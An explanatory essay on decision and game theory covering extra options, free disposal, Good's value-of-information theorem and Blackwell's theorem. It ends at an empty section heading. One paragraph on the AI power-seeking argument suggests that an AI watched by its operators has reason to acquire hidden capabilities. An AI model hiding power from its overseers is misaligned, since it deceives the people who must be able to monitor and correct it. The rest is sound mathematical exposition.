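# Why extra options never hurt an ideal lone decision-maker but can hurt in strategic settings

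## The puzzle in one small game

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. A standard result is that an ideal agent acting alone never does worse for having an extra option or free information. Game theory is the study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, and it has many cases in which an extra option or free information harms the agent who receives it. Both findings are correct, because the single-agent result rests on an assumption about the world that is often false when agents notice and respond to one another.

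The reasoning behind the single-agent result is so simple that people often rely on it without stating it. If you are doing X and someone offers you Y as well, you can take Y if it is better and ignore it if it is worse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, describes this intuition in *Harmful Options* (2008). When the alternative is worse, "you can always just go on doing X", so having more options should give you more power.

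### Choosing alone

An agent's menu is the set of acts open to it. To compare acts, theorists give each outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. Utility need not be a feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, many theorists define it so that it applies to a bee, a firm or a country as well as to a person.

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility."

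In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller has to cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who cross the second, and cobras kill 20% of those who cross the third. If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the crossings have expected utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. When only the cobra bridge is open, the best the traveller can do is 0.8. Opening the rocky bridge as well raises this to 0.9, while opening a fourth bridge instead, one worse than the cobra bridge, leaves it at 0.8. No new bridge can lower the traveller's best expected utility, because the danger from the rocks and cobras doesn't depend on how many bridges are open.

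Now suppose the traveller is a fugitive, and a pursuer with a gun waits on the far bank. She can watch only one bridge, and she picks it by predicting which one he will choose. The danger at each bridge now depends on where she expects him to cross. That expectation depends on which bridges he has, so she may move when a new one opens.

### One act, then two

The fugitive and the pursuer are in a game, meaning that each agent's result depends on what the others choose, and they choose with that in mind. Osborne (2002), in the game theory textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium*, describes a game by listing the players, the acts open to each, and each player's preferences over every combination of acts. Players choose without seeing each other's choice.

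Two players, Row and Column, play a game. Row has only one act, T, while Column can play L or R. If Column plays L, Row gets 3 and Column gets 2. If he plays R, Row gets 0 and Column gets 1. Column prefers 2 to 1, so he plays L, and Row gets 3.

Now add a second act, B, to Row's menu. Each cell gives Row's payoff and then Column's.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays T | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
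| Row plays B | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

We can think of L as trusting Row and R as playing safe. R gives Column a payoff of 1 whatever Row does. L gives him 2 if Row plays T and 0 if she plays B.

Row does better with B whichever move Column makes. She gets 4 instead of 3 against L, and 1 instead of 0 against R, so she will play B. Column can see this, and he plays R because against B it gives him 1, while L gives him 0. Row ends up with 1. She got 3 before she had B, and the only change was that she gained an option that is better than her old one against either of Column's moves. Column is worse off too, down from 2 to 1.

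B and R form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing only their own act. Row would get 0 by moving to T, and Column would get 0 by moving to L. No other cell is an equilibrium. From T and L, Row would move to B; from B and L, Column would move to R; from T and R, either player would want to move. So the comparison between 3 and 1 does not depend on picking a convenient equilibrium out of several.

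Suppose instead that Row gets B and Column does not find out. He thinks he is still in the original game and plays L. Row plays B and gets 4, her best result of all, while Column gets 0. The same act, on the same menu, with the same payoffs, is worth 1 more than nothing extra at all when Column is ignorant of it and 2 less when he knows. (Abraham Neyman proved a general result of this kind for secret information.)

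Game theorists usually assume that players like Column have common knowledge of everyone's menus and payoffs, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the idea with students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that only she knows. Once a student says it aloud, they all know that they all know, and the fact becomes common knowledge.

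The T/B game requires much less than that. Column only has to know that Row has B, that B gives her a higher payoff, and that she acts on her payoffs. Row needs to know nothing about Column, since B is better for her whatever he plays. Column does not even have to be certain. If he thinks Row will play B with probability *p*, L gives him 2(1 − *p*) on average and R gives him 1, so he switches to R once *p* exceeds one half. If he suspects strongly enough that Row has B, he plays R even when she has only T, and she gets 0.

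### Why Row cannot just ignore B

The obvious reply is that Row should ignore B and keep playing T, which earned her 3 before and is still available.

But suppose she resolves to play T. If Column believes she will and plays L, she gets 3 by playing T but 4 by switching to B. Column can work this out too, so he plays R whatever she has privately resolved. If she still plays T, she gets 0 instead of the 1 she would get from B. Telling him her plan doesn't help either, because she would tell him the same thing if she meant to play B.

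An honest Row might keep her word, but then breaking it would lower her payoff, and the 4 in that cell would be too high. If breaking it lowered her payoff by more than 1, T would be her better act against L, and we would have a different game.

Row needs a way to make B unavailable or unattractive, and Column has to be able to see that she has done it. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of negotiation on this point. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay no more than $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer and can hold out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays over $16,000. Paying $19,000 would have left him $1,000 ahead before the bet, but now it would leave him $4,000 behind. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the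 sale, so the buyer has gained by making some of his own options worse.

Schelling writes that the bet is "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand it. He adds that it must be hard to undo, because otherwise the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The same conditions apply to Row. If she gives up B in secret, Column still plays R and she gets 0. If she gives it up in public but can easily take it back, Column has no reason to stop playing R.

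If Row could bind herself in advance, B could not hurt her. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2016), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, compare three measures of how well a player can do in a two-player game with finitely many acts. When a player gains acts, the payoff she can guarantee against any play by the other side never falls, and neither does the payoff she can get by committing herself first, irrevocably and in view of the other player. Her equilibrium payoff can rise or fall.

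All three show up in the T/B game. Adding B raises the payoff Row can guarantee herself from 0 to 1. If she can commit to T, Column will answer with L and she will get 3, as before. She can do better by committing to play B with probability *p* and T otherwise, where Column knows *p* but not which move was drawn. He still plays L as long as *p* is below one half, so Row's average payoff is 3(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, or 3 + *p*, which she can bring as close to 3.5 as she likes. B therefore raises both what Row can guarantee and what she can get by committing, and lowers only her equilibrium payoff, from 3 to 1.

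Leonardos and Melolidakis call this "an undesired property of the Nash equilibrium", and they are interested in the commitment payoff as a rival way of solving games. Row's loss here depends little on the equilibrium concept, though the criticism may be fair for some games. B gives her a higher payoff whatever Column does, so she can choose it without any theory of equilibrium, and Column need only expect her to see this in order to choose R. Row can avoid the loss only if she has an actual means of commitment, which depends on her situation.

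### Which act, and which game

Which option Row should play and which game she would rather be in are separate questions that are easy to confuse. If she has both T and B, she should play B. But she would rather be in the game without B, where she gets 3 instead of 1. So if someone offers her B in front of Column, she should refuse it, and if she already has it, she should be willing to give up almost 2 units of payoff to destroy it while he watches. If she can do neither, she should play B.

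The argument that "you can always ignore it" starts from a fact about choosing within a problem, namely that a larger menu still contains the old acts. It ends with a claim about which of two problems it is better to face. The statistician L. J. Savage made the corresponding move for information. As Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, recounts, Savage compared a basic problem, in which a person simply chooses an act, with a derived problem, in which the person chooses from the same acts after seeing the result of an experiment. The derived problem cannot be worth less, Savage argued, because "the person is free to ignore the observation." I. J. Good later gave the best-known proof, and textbooks usually confine the claim to people deciding alone. (Wheeler argues that even there it needs more conditions than most theorists admit.)

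Let *q* be the probability that Column plays L. Then T is worth 3*q* to Row, and B is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) = 3*q* + 1. The single-agent argument is therefore right that, for any fixed *q*, having B available makes Row better off, by exactly 1. But in this game *q* depends on what Column believes about Row's options. It is 1 when he thinks she has only T and 0 when he knows she has B. Her payoff therefore falls from 3 × 1 = 3 to 3 × 0 + 1 = 1, because she gains 1 from having B but loses 3 from Column's knowing that she has it.

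Each player in an equilibrium does face a single-agent problem. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, describes each player in a steady state as facing a one-person decision in which everyone else's acts stay fixed. Within Row's one-person problem, extra acts can't hurt her. But she faces a different one-person problem in the game with B than in the game without it.

A player can also lose without gaining a new act. Seeman (2013), in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, gives a game with two acts for each player in which Player 1 gets 3 in equilibrium. Offering Player 1 a subsidy of 2 for using the act he had been avoiding raises his payoff in two cells of the table and lowers it in none. The subsidised act becomes his best choice whatever Player 2 does, so Player 2 changes his own act in reply, and Player 1 ends up with 0, subsidy included. Seeman credits Neyman with the warning that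 such comparisons are between two different games, so perhaps we should not be surprised when the results defy intuition. That seems right, and it applies to Row as well. Anyone who says that an option cannot hurt because its owner can ignore it is assuming that everything else stays the same when the option is added.

In the T/B game, the argument "you can always ignore it" is sound if *q* stays the same when Row's menu grows. This happens if Column is a machine that plays L on a timer, or a player who never learns about B.

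The question bears on the well-known power-seeking argument, which holds that AI agents with most goals will seek power because power helps to achieve most goals. Much of the argument's appeal comes from the idea that an agent can always ignore useless options. The theorems that support it assume an environment that follows a fixed rule, so the counterpart of *q* does not change when the agent's options do. An AI system whose operators and rivals monitor its capabilities may be closer to Row's position, and a new capability that they know about could leave it worse off by its own standards. But Row got her best result, 4, when she had B and Column did not know, so an agent in her place has a reason to acquire hidden power as well as a reason to turn down power that others can see.

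## Proofs that extra options and free information never hurt a lone decision-maker

### A larger menu

Extra acts cannot hurt a lone agent. Let *M* be the agent's menu, and let *N* be a menu that contains every act in *M* and some others. Write *V*(*M*) for the expected utility of the best act in *M*. That act is also in *N*, so the best act in *N* is at least as good, and *V*(*N*) ≥ *V*(*M*). If none of the new acts beats the best old one, the agent gains nothing. Otherwise it gains the difference in expected utility between the best new act and the best old one.

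An infinite menu may have no best act. For example, someone who can choose any sum below $100 has no best choice. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, treats the value of such a menu as the smallest number that no act in it exceeds, which here is 100. The argument then works as before.

Savage also shows that removing old acts does no harm if, for each one removed, the new menu has an act whose consequences are at least as good in every state of the world. The traveller at the river, for example, is no worse off if someone closes the cobra bridge and opens another that is safe whenever the cobra bridge is.

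The proof assumes that the probabilities are the same for both menus. This assumption fails in the T/B game, because Column stops playing L once he knows that Row has B.

### Free disposal

People often apply the menu argument to things that are not acts, such as goods, money or abilities. Someone with two eggs seems to have every option that someone with one egg has, because she can throw one away. *Free Disposal* (Bergstrom, 2018) opens with a case in which the buyer can't throw the extra egg away. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, a shop sells one egg for fivepence farthing and two for twopence, but anyone who buys two must eat both. Alice buys one, because the eggs might not be nice.

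When Alice has two eggs, the only act on her menu is eating both. Because that menu does not include eating one, the proof cannot show that two eggs are at least as good as one. If she could throw eggs away without effort or expense, she could eat two, one or none when she had two eggs, and one or none when she had one. The first menu would then contain the second, and the proof would apply.

Free disposal is the ability to discard or ignore something at no cost and with no other effect. Under this assumption, having more things means having a larger menu. An agent disposes of an option by not choosing it, which is free if the agent pays nothing for having the option and leaving it unused changes nothing else.

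Economists often build the assumption into their models of production. If a firm can make one tonne of steel from two tonnes of ore, they assume that it can also make one tonne from three, or half a tonne from two, by throwing away whatever is left over. Bergstrom explains that prices then cannot be negative in a competitive equilibrium, where prices balance supply and demand. If a good had a negative price, people would pay others to take it away, and a firm that could discard any amount of it, using no other inputs and producing nothing harmful, could collect these payments without limit.

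Some goods do not meet the condition. Shutting down a large power station and starting it again can be so expensive that the operator prefers to pay customers to take the electricity. (Discarding goods can also move market prices, but then other people are responding, and the problem no longer has only one agent in it.)

### Keeping a menu open

So far the agent has chosen an act straight away, but people often choose a menu now and an act from it later, as when they pick a restaurant in the morning and order in the evening. The economist Tjalling Koopmans was one of the first to try to formalise the value of waiting. His *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962), a discussion paper that appeared in a book in 1964, considers people who do not yet know what they will want. In a discussion at a conference on economic planning, he described a planner who gives up some satisfaction today "to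 leave open more doors in the future". Such a planner might build machinery that can make many different goods, even though more specialised machinery would be cheaper if the planner already knew which goods to make.

Ahn and Sarver (2021) illustrate the idea with a diner who does not know whether she will want salad or steak tonight. Suppose each is equally likely, and she gets a utility of 10 from the dish she turns out to want and 4 from the other. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 7 to her, the average of 10 and 4, and so is one that serves only steak. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because she can order whichever she wants when she gets there.

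If she already knew that she would want steak, the steak restaurant and the one with both dishes would each be worth 10, because salad would add nothing. An agent who is sure of her tastes values a combined menu exactly as much as the better of its two parts, but one who is unsure can value it more than either part.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents who rank every menu at least as high as any smaller menu it contains, and who may prefer a combined menu to both of its parts. He also assumed that if adding salad to a menu is worth nothing, adding it to a longer version of that menu is worth nothing either. He proved that such an agent ranks menus as if she were unsure of her later tastes. We can calculate a menu's value by taking the utility of its best item for each possible taste, multiplying it by that taste's probability, and adding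 the results.

This sum shows why flexibility cannot hurt. When the menu grows, the best item for each taste is at least as good as before, so no term can fall. Kreps worked in the other direction, deriving the sum from the rankings. He assumed that agents like flexibility and did not argue that everyone should.

The rankings alone do not show how likely the diner thinks each taste is, because a taste that is likely but matters little to her can affect her choice of menu as much as one that is unlikely but matters a lot. Ahn and Sarver therefore combine her choice of menu with what she later orders from it. If she anticipates her later choices correctly, the two together determine both the probabilities and the size of the utilities.

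The diner gains 3 from the second dish only because she finds out what she wants before she orders. If she had to order in the morning, a restaurant with both dishes would be worth 7, the same as a restaurant with one. If the restaurant served only salad, finding out early what she wanted would be worth nothing, because she would eat salad anyway.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the standard theorem about free information in 1967. He showed that an agent who can look at a free signal before choosing does at least as well on average as one who chooses without looking.

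Suppose a driller knows that exactly one of two fields has oil, the north field with probability 0.6 and the south field with probability 0.4. He can drill only one. Oil is worth 10 to him and a dry hole is worth 0. Without more information he should drill north, which has an expected value of 6.

Now suppose he can get a free survey that picks the right field 80% of the time, whichever field that is. The table shows how much each survey result contributes to the expected utility of each act. For example, the probability that the oil is in the north and the survey picks north is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which contributes 4.8 to the expected utility of drilling north.

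| | Drill north | Drill south |
|---|---|---|
| Survey picks north | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Survey picks south | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

Without the survey, the driller has to choose a single column, and the better one adds up to 6. If he sees the survey first, he can choose the larger number in each row. This gives him 4.8 + 3.2 = 8, so the survey is worth 2 to him.

Good's proof extends the same comparison to any number of states, acts and results. Let *s* be a state, *a* an act and *r* a result of the signal, and let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the utility of act *a* in state *s*. The steps follow, with the driller's numbers beside them.

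1. Without the signal, the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. This is worth maxₐ Σₛ P(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*), where Σₛ means "add up over all the states". For the driller it is 6.

2. After seeing result *r*, the agent replaces P(*s*) with P(*s* | *r*), the probability of the state given the result, and picks the best act again. This is worth maxₐ Σₛ P(*s* | *r*) *u*(*a*, *s*). When the survey picks north, the probability of oil in the north rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.857, so drilling north is worth about 8.57. When it picks south, the probability of oil in the south rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.727, and drilling south is worth about 7.27.

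3. Before seeing the result, the agent values the signal at the average of these amounts, Σᵣ P(*r*) maxₐ Σₛ P(*s* | *r*) *u*(*a*, *s*). For the driller it is 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.27, which comes to 8.

4. P(*r*) is the same for every act, so we can move it inside the maximum. P(*r*) times P(*s* | *r*) is the probability that *s* and *r* both occur. If we write *g*(*r*, *a*) for Σₛ P(*s* and *r*) *u*(*a*, *s*), the value with the signal is Σᵣ maxₐ *g*(*r*, *a*). The four numbers in the body of the table are the driller's values of *g*.

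5. Adding up P(*s* and *r*) over all the results gives P(*s*). So the value without the signal, from step 1, is maxₐ Σᵣ *g*(*r*, *a*).

6. Let *b* be the best act without the signal. In each row of the table, the largest entry is at least as large as the entry for *b*. Adding up the rows gives Σᵣ maxₐ *g*(*r*, *a*) ≥ Σᵣ *g*(*r*, *b*) = maxₐ Σᵣ *g*(*r*, *a*), which is the theorem.

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two values differ only in the order of two operations. The agent takes the maximum before adding up if it has the signal, and after adding up if it doesn't.

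Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, reaches the same conclusion with almost no algebra by using Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if you would prefer one option to another on learning that something is true, and also on learning that it is false, you should prefer it before you know. In Savage's example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Democrat would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Republican would win, so he should buy it now. Similarly, whichever field the survey picks, the driller will think his new choice at least as good as the one he would have made without the survey, so he should want the survey beforehand.

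### When a signal is worth something

The inequality is strict if there is some chance of a result after which the agent's original choice is no longer among the best acts. Otherwise, the signal is worth nothing.

A signal can therefore change an agent's beliefs and still be worthless. Suppose the survey is right only 55% of the time. When it indicates south, the probability of oil in the south rises from 0.4 to about 0.45. The driller should still drill north, so he does no better than he would without the survey. The survey helps only if it is right more than 60% of the time. The 55% survey is a counterexample to Wheeler's stronger claim that a free signal is strictly worth having unless it is probabilistically independent of what the agent wants to know, since the survey is not independent of where the oil is.

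The gain is also only an average. With the 80% survey, there is a probability of 0.12 that the oil is in the north but the survey indicates south. The driller then drills a dry hole, though he would have found oil without the survey. This costs him 1.2 on average, but he gains 3.2 on average from the cases in which the oil is in the south and the survey correctly indicates south, so the survey is worth 2.

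True evidence can also mislead. In an example from Pettigrew, you think that sunny, windy and rainy weather are equally likely. Staying in gives you 8 whatever the weather, while going out gives you 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy. Going out is worth 7 on average, so you would stay in. Then you learn, correctly, that it is not raining. Going out is now worth 10 on average, so you go out. If it is windy, you get 6 instead of the 8 you would have got by staying in.

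It was still worth finding out whether it was raining. If it is sunny, you gain 6 by knowing, and if it is windy, you lose 2. If it is rainy, you stay in as before. The average gain is 4/3. The theorem implies that an agent should expect to gain from free information, but the agent may still regret having looked.

### Information as a larger menu

The theorem about information is really a case of the theorem about menus. A signal allows the agent to choose a plan, meaning a rule that assigns an act to each result. The driller had two acts without the survey. With it he has four plans:

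| Plan | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Drill north whatever the survey picks | 6 |
| Drill south whatever the survey picks | 4 |
| Drill where the survey picks | 8 |
| Drill where the survey does not pick | 2 |

The first two plans ignore the survey, so they are worth the same as the two original acts. The menu of plans therefore contains the old menu, and the best plan is at least as good as the best original act. Ignoring a signal plays the same role here as throwing away an egg did for Alice.

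This is the reasoning behind Savage's remark that "the person is free to ignore the observation". The argument takes only a few lines in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and Savage leaves much of the formal work as exercises. One exercise is to show that the menu of plans extends the menu of acts, and another is to show that a menu is worth at least as much as any menu it extends.

The number of plans grows quickly. In Savage's main example, a shopper can buy 0, 1, 2 or 3 pounds of grapes. The grapes are poor with probability 1/4, fair with probability 1/2 and excellent with probability 1/4. Buying three pounds gives the shopper a utility of 6 if the grapes are excellent and −6 if they are poor. Without more information, the best act is to buy one pound, which has an expected utility of 1.

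Savage then supposes that the shopper can taste a few grapes or ask another customer about them, with five possible results. With four acts and five results, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 plans. The best plan is to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds as the result goes from least to most favourable, and it is worth about 1.26. The shopper should therefore be willing to pay up to 0.26 for the observation. If the shopper could find out the quality for certain, the best plan would be worth 2.

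Only four of the 1,024 plans ignore the observation, and many of the others are terrible, such as buying three pounds when the grapes taste worst and none when they taste best. The extra plans do no harm, because the shopper doesn't have to choose them. In his version of the argument, Good also specifies exactly when the gain is zero.

### From Ramsey to Good

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proved a version of the theorem before Good did, in two manuscript pages that he wrote in the 1920s and never published. A journal later printed them as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

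Ramsey's proof depends on the shape of a curve, which the driller's problem illustrates. Let *p* be the probability that the oil is in the north. Drilling north is worth 10*p* and drilling south is worth 10(1 − *p*). Plotted against *p*, each value is a straight line, and the value of the best act is the higher of the two at each point. This forms a V with its lowest point at *p* = 0.5, where either act is worth 5.

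Before the survey, *p* is 0.6 and the V has a height of 6. The survey will move *p* either up to 0.857, where the height is 8.57, or down to 0.273, where it is 7.27. A straight line between those two points has a height of 8 at *p* = 0.6, and the difference of 2 is the value of the survey. A straight line between two points on a V never passes below the V, so this value cannot be negative.

In Ramsey's own case, the agent can adjust the act continuously, and the best setting changes with *p*. The V becomes a smooth curve that bends upward everywhere. A straight line between any two points on the curve lies strictly above it, so any evidence that can change *p* has some value. Wheeler's stronger claim is therefore true in this setting. It fails for the 55% survey because that survey can move *p* only to about 0.55 or about 0.65, and both points are on the same straight arm of the V.

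Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who spent the academic year 1929–30 in Cambridge, seems to have published the first proof. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) reconstructs the argument of her 1931 paper "Why do We Prefer Probabilities Relative to Many Data?". In her example, a card has been drawn from a full pack and lies face down, so the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. We then notice a mark on its back, and we know that only 1/5 of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Both probabilities are correct given the evidence behind them, and Hosiasson asks why we should prefer the second.

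Hosiasson argued that we do better by acting on free information, and she proved this for a series of bets. Torsell illustrates her proof with a bag of coins in which red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30% of the time. If 40% of the coins are red and the rest blue, a coin drawn at random lands heads half the time. Someone who bets on each toss without seeing the coin wins about 50 bets in 100. Someone who can see its colour bets on heads for red coins and tails for blue ones, and wins about 74.

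Her first argument assumes that probabilities match actual frequencies, so that the better-informed gambler actually wins at least as much. She wanted a result that did not depend on this, so her second argument compares expected winnings instead. It still assumes that each kind of coin turns up as often as its probability suggests, which Torsell finds puzzling because her mathematics does not seem to need that assumption. The main step is still the one in Good's proof. The informed gambler can always make the bet that the uninformed one would have made, and will switch only to a bet that looks at least as good.

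Hosiasson had read Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" before it was published, and she thanked a colleague for showing it to her. The Gestapo murdered her in Vilnius in 1942. Philosophers largely overlooked her proof until recently.

Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer discussed the value of sampling in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and Good acknowledged their influence. Economists more often cite David Blackwell's 1951 work, which also compares sources of information.

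### The problem Good wanted to solve

Good wrote his three-page paper to answer a question about the nature of probability. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer had criticised the view that probability is a logical relation between a statement and the evidence for it. On this view, how probable the evidence makes the statement depends only on what the two mean, not on anyone's opinion.

Ayer imagined someone thinking of betting on a horse named Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning relative to the evidence that the champion jockey will ride it, and another relative to that fact and many others about the race. If both probability claims are just true statements about logical relations, it is hard to see why the gambler should use the second. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had laid down a principle that people should use all the evidence they have, but Ayer wanted to know what justified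 it.

John Maynard Keynes had already asked in 1921 whether we should prefer a probability that rests on more knowledge, and he called the question "highly perplexing". Philosophers still discuss the question. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz (2025) notes that, for predictions about a single case, the principle amounts to using the narrowest relevant class for which we have evidence. For Hosiasson's card, that is the class of marked cards rather than the whole pack.

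Good answered that someone who uses more evidence can expect to make better decisions. He noticed a gap in this answer, since his theorem is about whether to gather new evidence, while Carnap's principle is about whether to use evidence one already has. He replied that we can treat our existing evidence as a written record. Consulting the record is itself an observation, so the theorem applies to it too if consulting it takes almost no time or effort.

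This works as a reply to the gambler, who wants to win the bet. It is less useful to someone who wants to know how likely Eclipse is to win but has no decision to make. Hosiasson had already conceded that her solution counted as a theory of knowledge "only from a pragmatistic point of view". Pettigrew describes a 1997 theorem by Graham Oddie that does not depend on bets or decisions. Oddie measured how close a person's degrees of belief are to the truth, and proved that gathering free evidence never lowers their expected accuracy and often raises it.

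## Blackwell's theorem on comparing sources of information

Good's theorem compares having a signal with having none. It implies that the driller should accept a free survey, but not which survey he should choose if two firms offer him different ones and he has time for only one. The statistician David Blackwell studied this kind of choice in the early 1950s. His theorem identifies when one signal is at least as good as another for every expected-utility maximizer, whatever their beliefs and whatever decision they face.

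### Signals and noise as tables

We can write a signal as a table with a row for each state and a column for each result. Each entry is the probability of that result in that state, so every row adds up to 1. This is the driller's 80% survey:

| | Survey picks north | Survey picks south |
|---|---|---|
| Oil in the north | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Oil in the south | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Now suppose that a careless clerk passes the result on to the driller and flips it a quarter of the time. The clerk has no idea where the oil is. His mistakes make a second table:

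| | Clerk reports north | Clerk reports south |
|---|---|---|
| Survey picks north | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Survey picks south | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If the oil is in the north, the clerk reports north either when the survey is right and he passes it on correctly, or when the survey is wrong and he flips it. The probability that he reports north is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. Calculating every entry this way is matrix multiplication, and the product of the two tables describes a signal that is right 65% of the time. A driller who follows the clerk's reports gets 6.5 on average, more than the 6 he gets with no survey and less than the 8 he gets from the survey itself.

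A signal *Y* is a garbling of a signal *X* if *Y* = *XG*, where *G* is a table with no negative entries whose rows each add up to 1. Each row of *G* corresponds to a result of *X*, so the noise can depend on what the survey picked but not on where the oil is. Adding more noise cannot undo the clerk's noise, because the only table that turns the 65% signal back into the 80% one has entries of 1.5 and −0.5, which are not probabilities.

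Forgetting is also a kind of garbling. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the example of someone who sees two independent draws of a signal and forgets the second. A second independent 80% survey would raise the driller's expected utility from 8 to 8.32, because he would then drill south only if both surveys picked it. If the two fields had been equally likely to have oil, the second survey would have been worth nothing, since he could do no better than follow the first.

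Blackwell's theorem is that *X* is worth at least as much as *Y* to every expected-utility maximizer, in every decision problem, exactly when *Y* is a garbling of *X*.

### Imitating a worse signal

One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. If *Y* is a garbling of *X*, someone who sees *X* can add the noise herself and then do whatever she would have done with *Y*.

Let *D* be any plan for using *Y*, written as a table with a row for each result and a column for each act. Multiplying *Y* by *D* gives the probability of each act in each state. Since *Y* = *XG*, and it makes no difference which pair of tables we multiply first,

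*YD* = (*XG*)*D* = *X*(*GD*).

The table *GD* is a plan for someone who sees *X*. She garbles the result with *G* and then follows *D*. In each state, she takes each act with the same probability as someone who sees only *Y* and follows *D*. Her expected utility is therefore the same, whatever the payoffs are and however likely she thinks each state is. The best plan for *X* is at least as good as this one.

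The driller can imitate the clerk by drilling where the survey picks with probability 0.75 and where it does not pick with probability 0.25. Always following the survey is worth 8 and always going against it is worth 2, so the mixture is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. He would do better to always follow the survey, but the proof requires only that he can imitate the clerk.

This is free disposal again, applied to information. *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) uses the term for the assumption that a better signal never costs less to produce than a worse one, because anyone with the better signal can get the worse one by discarding some information.

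Good's theorem is a special case. A signal whose rows are all the same is useless, because each result has the same probability wherever the oil is. It is also a garbling of every other signal, since anyone can ignore what they saw and draw a result at random. Every signal is therefore worth at least as much as a useless one. At the other extreme, every signal is a garbling of one that reveals the state for certain.

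A garbling can only pull beliefs back towards where they started, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains. The clerk's noisy report moves the driller's probability of oil in the north from 0.6 to either 0.736 or 0.447, while the survey itself moves it to either 0.857 or 0.273. Both pairs average 0.6 when weighted by how often they occur, but the clerk's are closer together. On Ramsey's V-shaped graph, the line joining the clerk's two points has a height of 6.5 at 0.6, compared with 8 for the survey's line.

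### Why only garblings are always worse

It is harder to prove the converse, that if *X* is worth at least as much as *Y* in every decision problem, then some noise table turns *X* into *Y*.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell could prove this only for two states, and he wrote that the general case was unsolved. Sherman and Stein then proved it for signals with finitely many results, as Blackwell reports in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). That paper gave a new proof that did not require finitely many results.

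Some modern proofs are short, including the one in Liang's notes, which follows de Oliveira's *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (2018). The proof assumes that *Y* is not a garbling of *X* and constructs a decision problem in which *Y* is worth more than *X*.

1. Give the agent one act for each result of *Y*, and name each act after its result. Someone who sees *Y* can take the act with the same name as the result. The table of her acts in each state is then just *Y*.

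2. Someone who sees *X* can produce any table of the form *XG*, where *G* is her plan. These tables are the garblings of *X*, and *Y* is not one of them.

3. Treat each table as a point in space, with one coordinate for each entry. The points that *X* can reach form a solid shape with no dents or holes, because an agent who can follow either of two plans can also toss a coin between them. The point *Y* lies outside the shape.

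4. A flat surface can always separate such a shape from a point outside it. The equation of that surface gives one number for each act in each state. If we use these numbers as payoffs and make the states equally likely, *Y* earns more than any plan based on *X*.

Given fixed probabilities for the states, each of these tables determines a joint distribution of acts and states, which is the probability of each act occurring with each state. Perez-Richet (2017), in *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem*, also uses the set of joint distributions that an agent can reach. He keeps her prior beliefs and menu fixed and varies only her utilities, which makes the result slightly stronger than the classical one.

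In one of Blackwell's examples, a fairly strong signal gives the result "yes" with probability 0 in the first of three states, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third. Another signal gives "yes" with probabilities 0.49, 0.5 and 0.52, which is almost pure noise. Garbling the strong signal into another yes-or-no signal always leaves the probability in the second state exactly halfway between the other two. Since 0.5 is not halfway between 0.49 and 0.52, the weak signal is not a garbling of the strong one. By Blackwell's theorem, there must then be some decision problem, though an odd one, in which the weak signal is more useful.

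By the theorem, someone must prefer the weak signal. Suppose the three states are equally likely, and you can take a bet that wins 1 in the first and third states and loses 2 in the second. Without information, the bet is worth 0 on average. After a "yes" from the strong signal, the first state is impossible and the third is twice as likely as the second, so the bet is still worth 0. The same is true after a "no", with the first and third states swapped, so the strong signal is useless to you. If you bet only after a "yes" from the weak signal, you gain (0.49 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.52)/3, or about 0.003, on average.

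Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves the hard direction with a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain equals the other's loss. A garbling requires a single noise table that works in every decision problem, but the agent might need different noise to imitate *Y* in each one. One player chooses a decision rule and the losses that go with it, and the other chooses the noise. The second player's equilibrium noise works against every choice the first player could make, so it provides the single table that the garbling requires.

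### Signals that cannot be ranked

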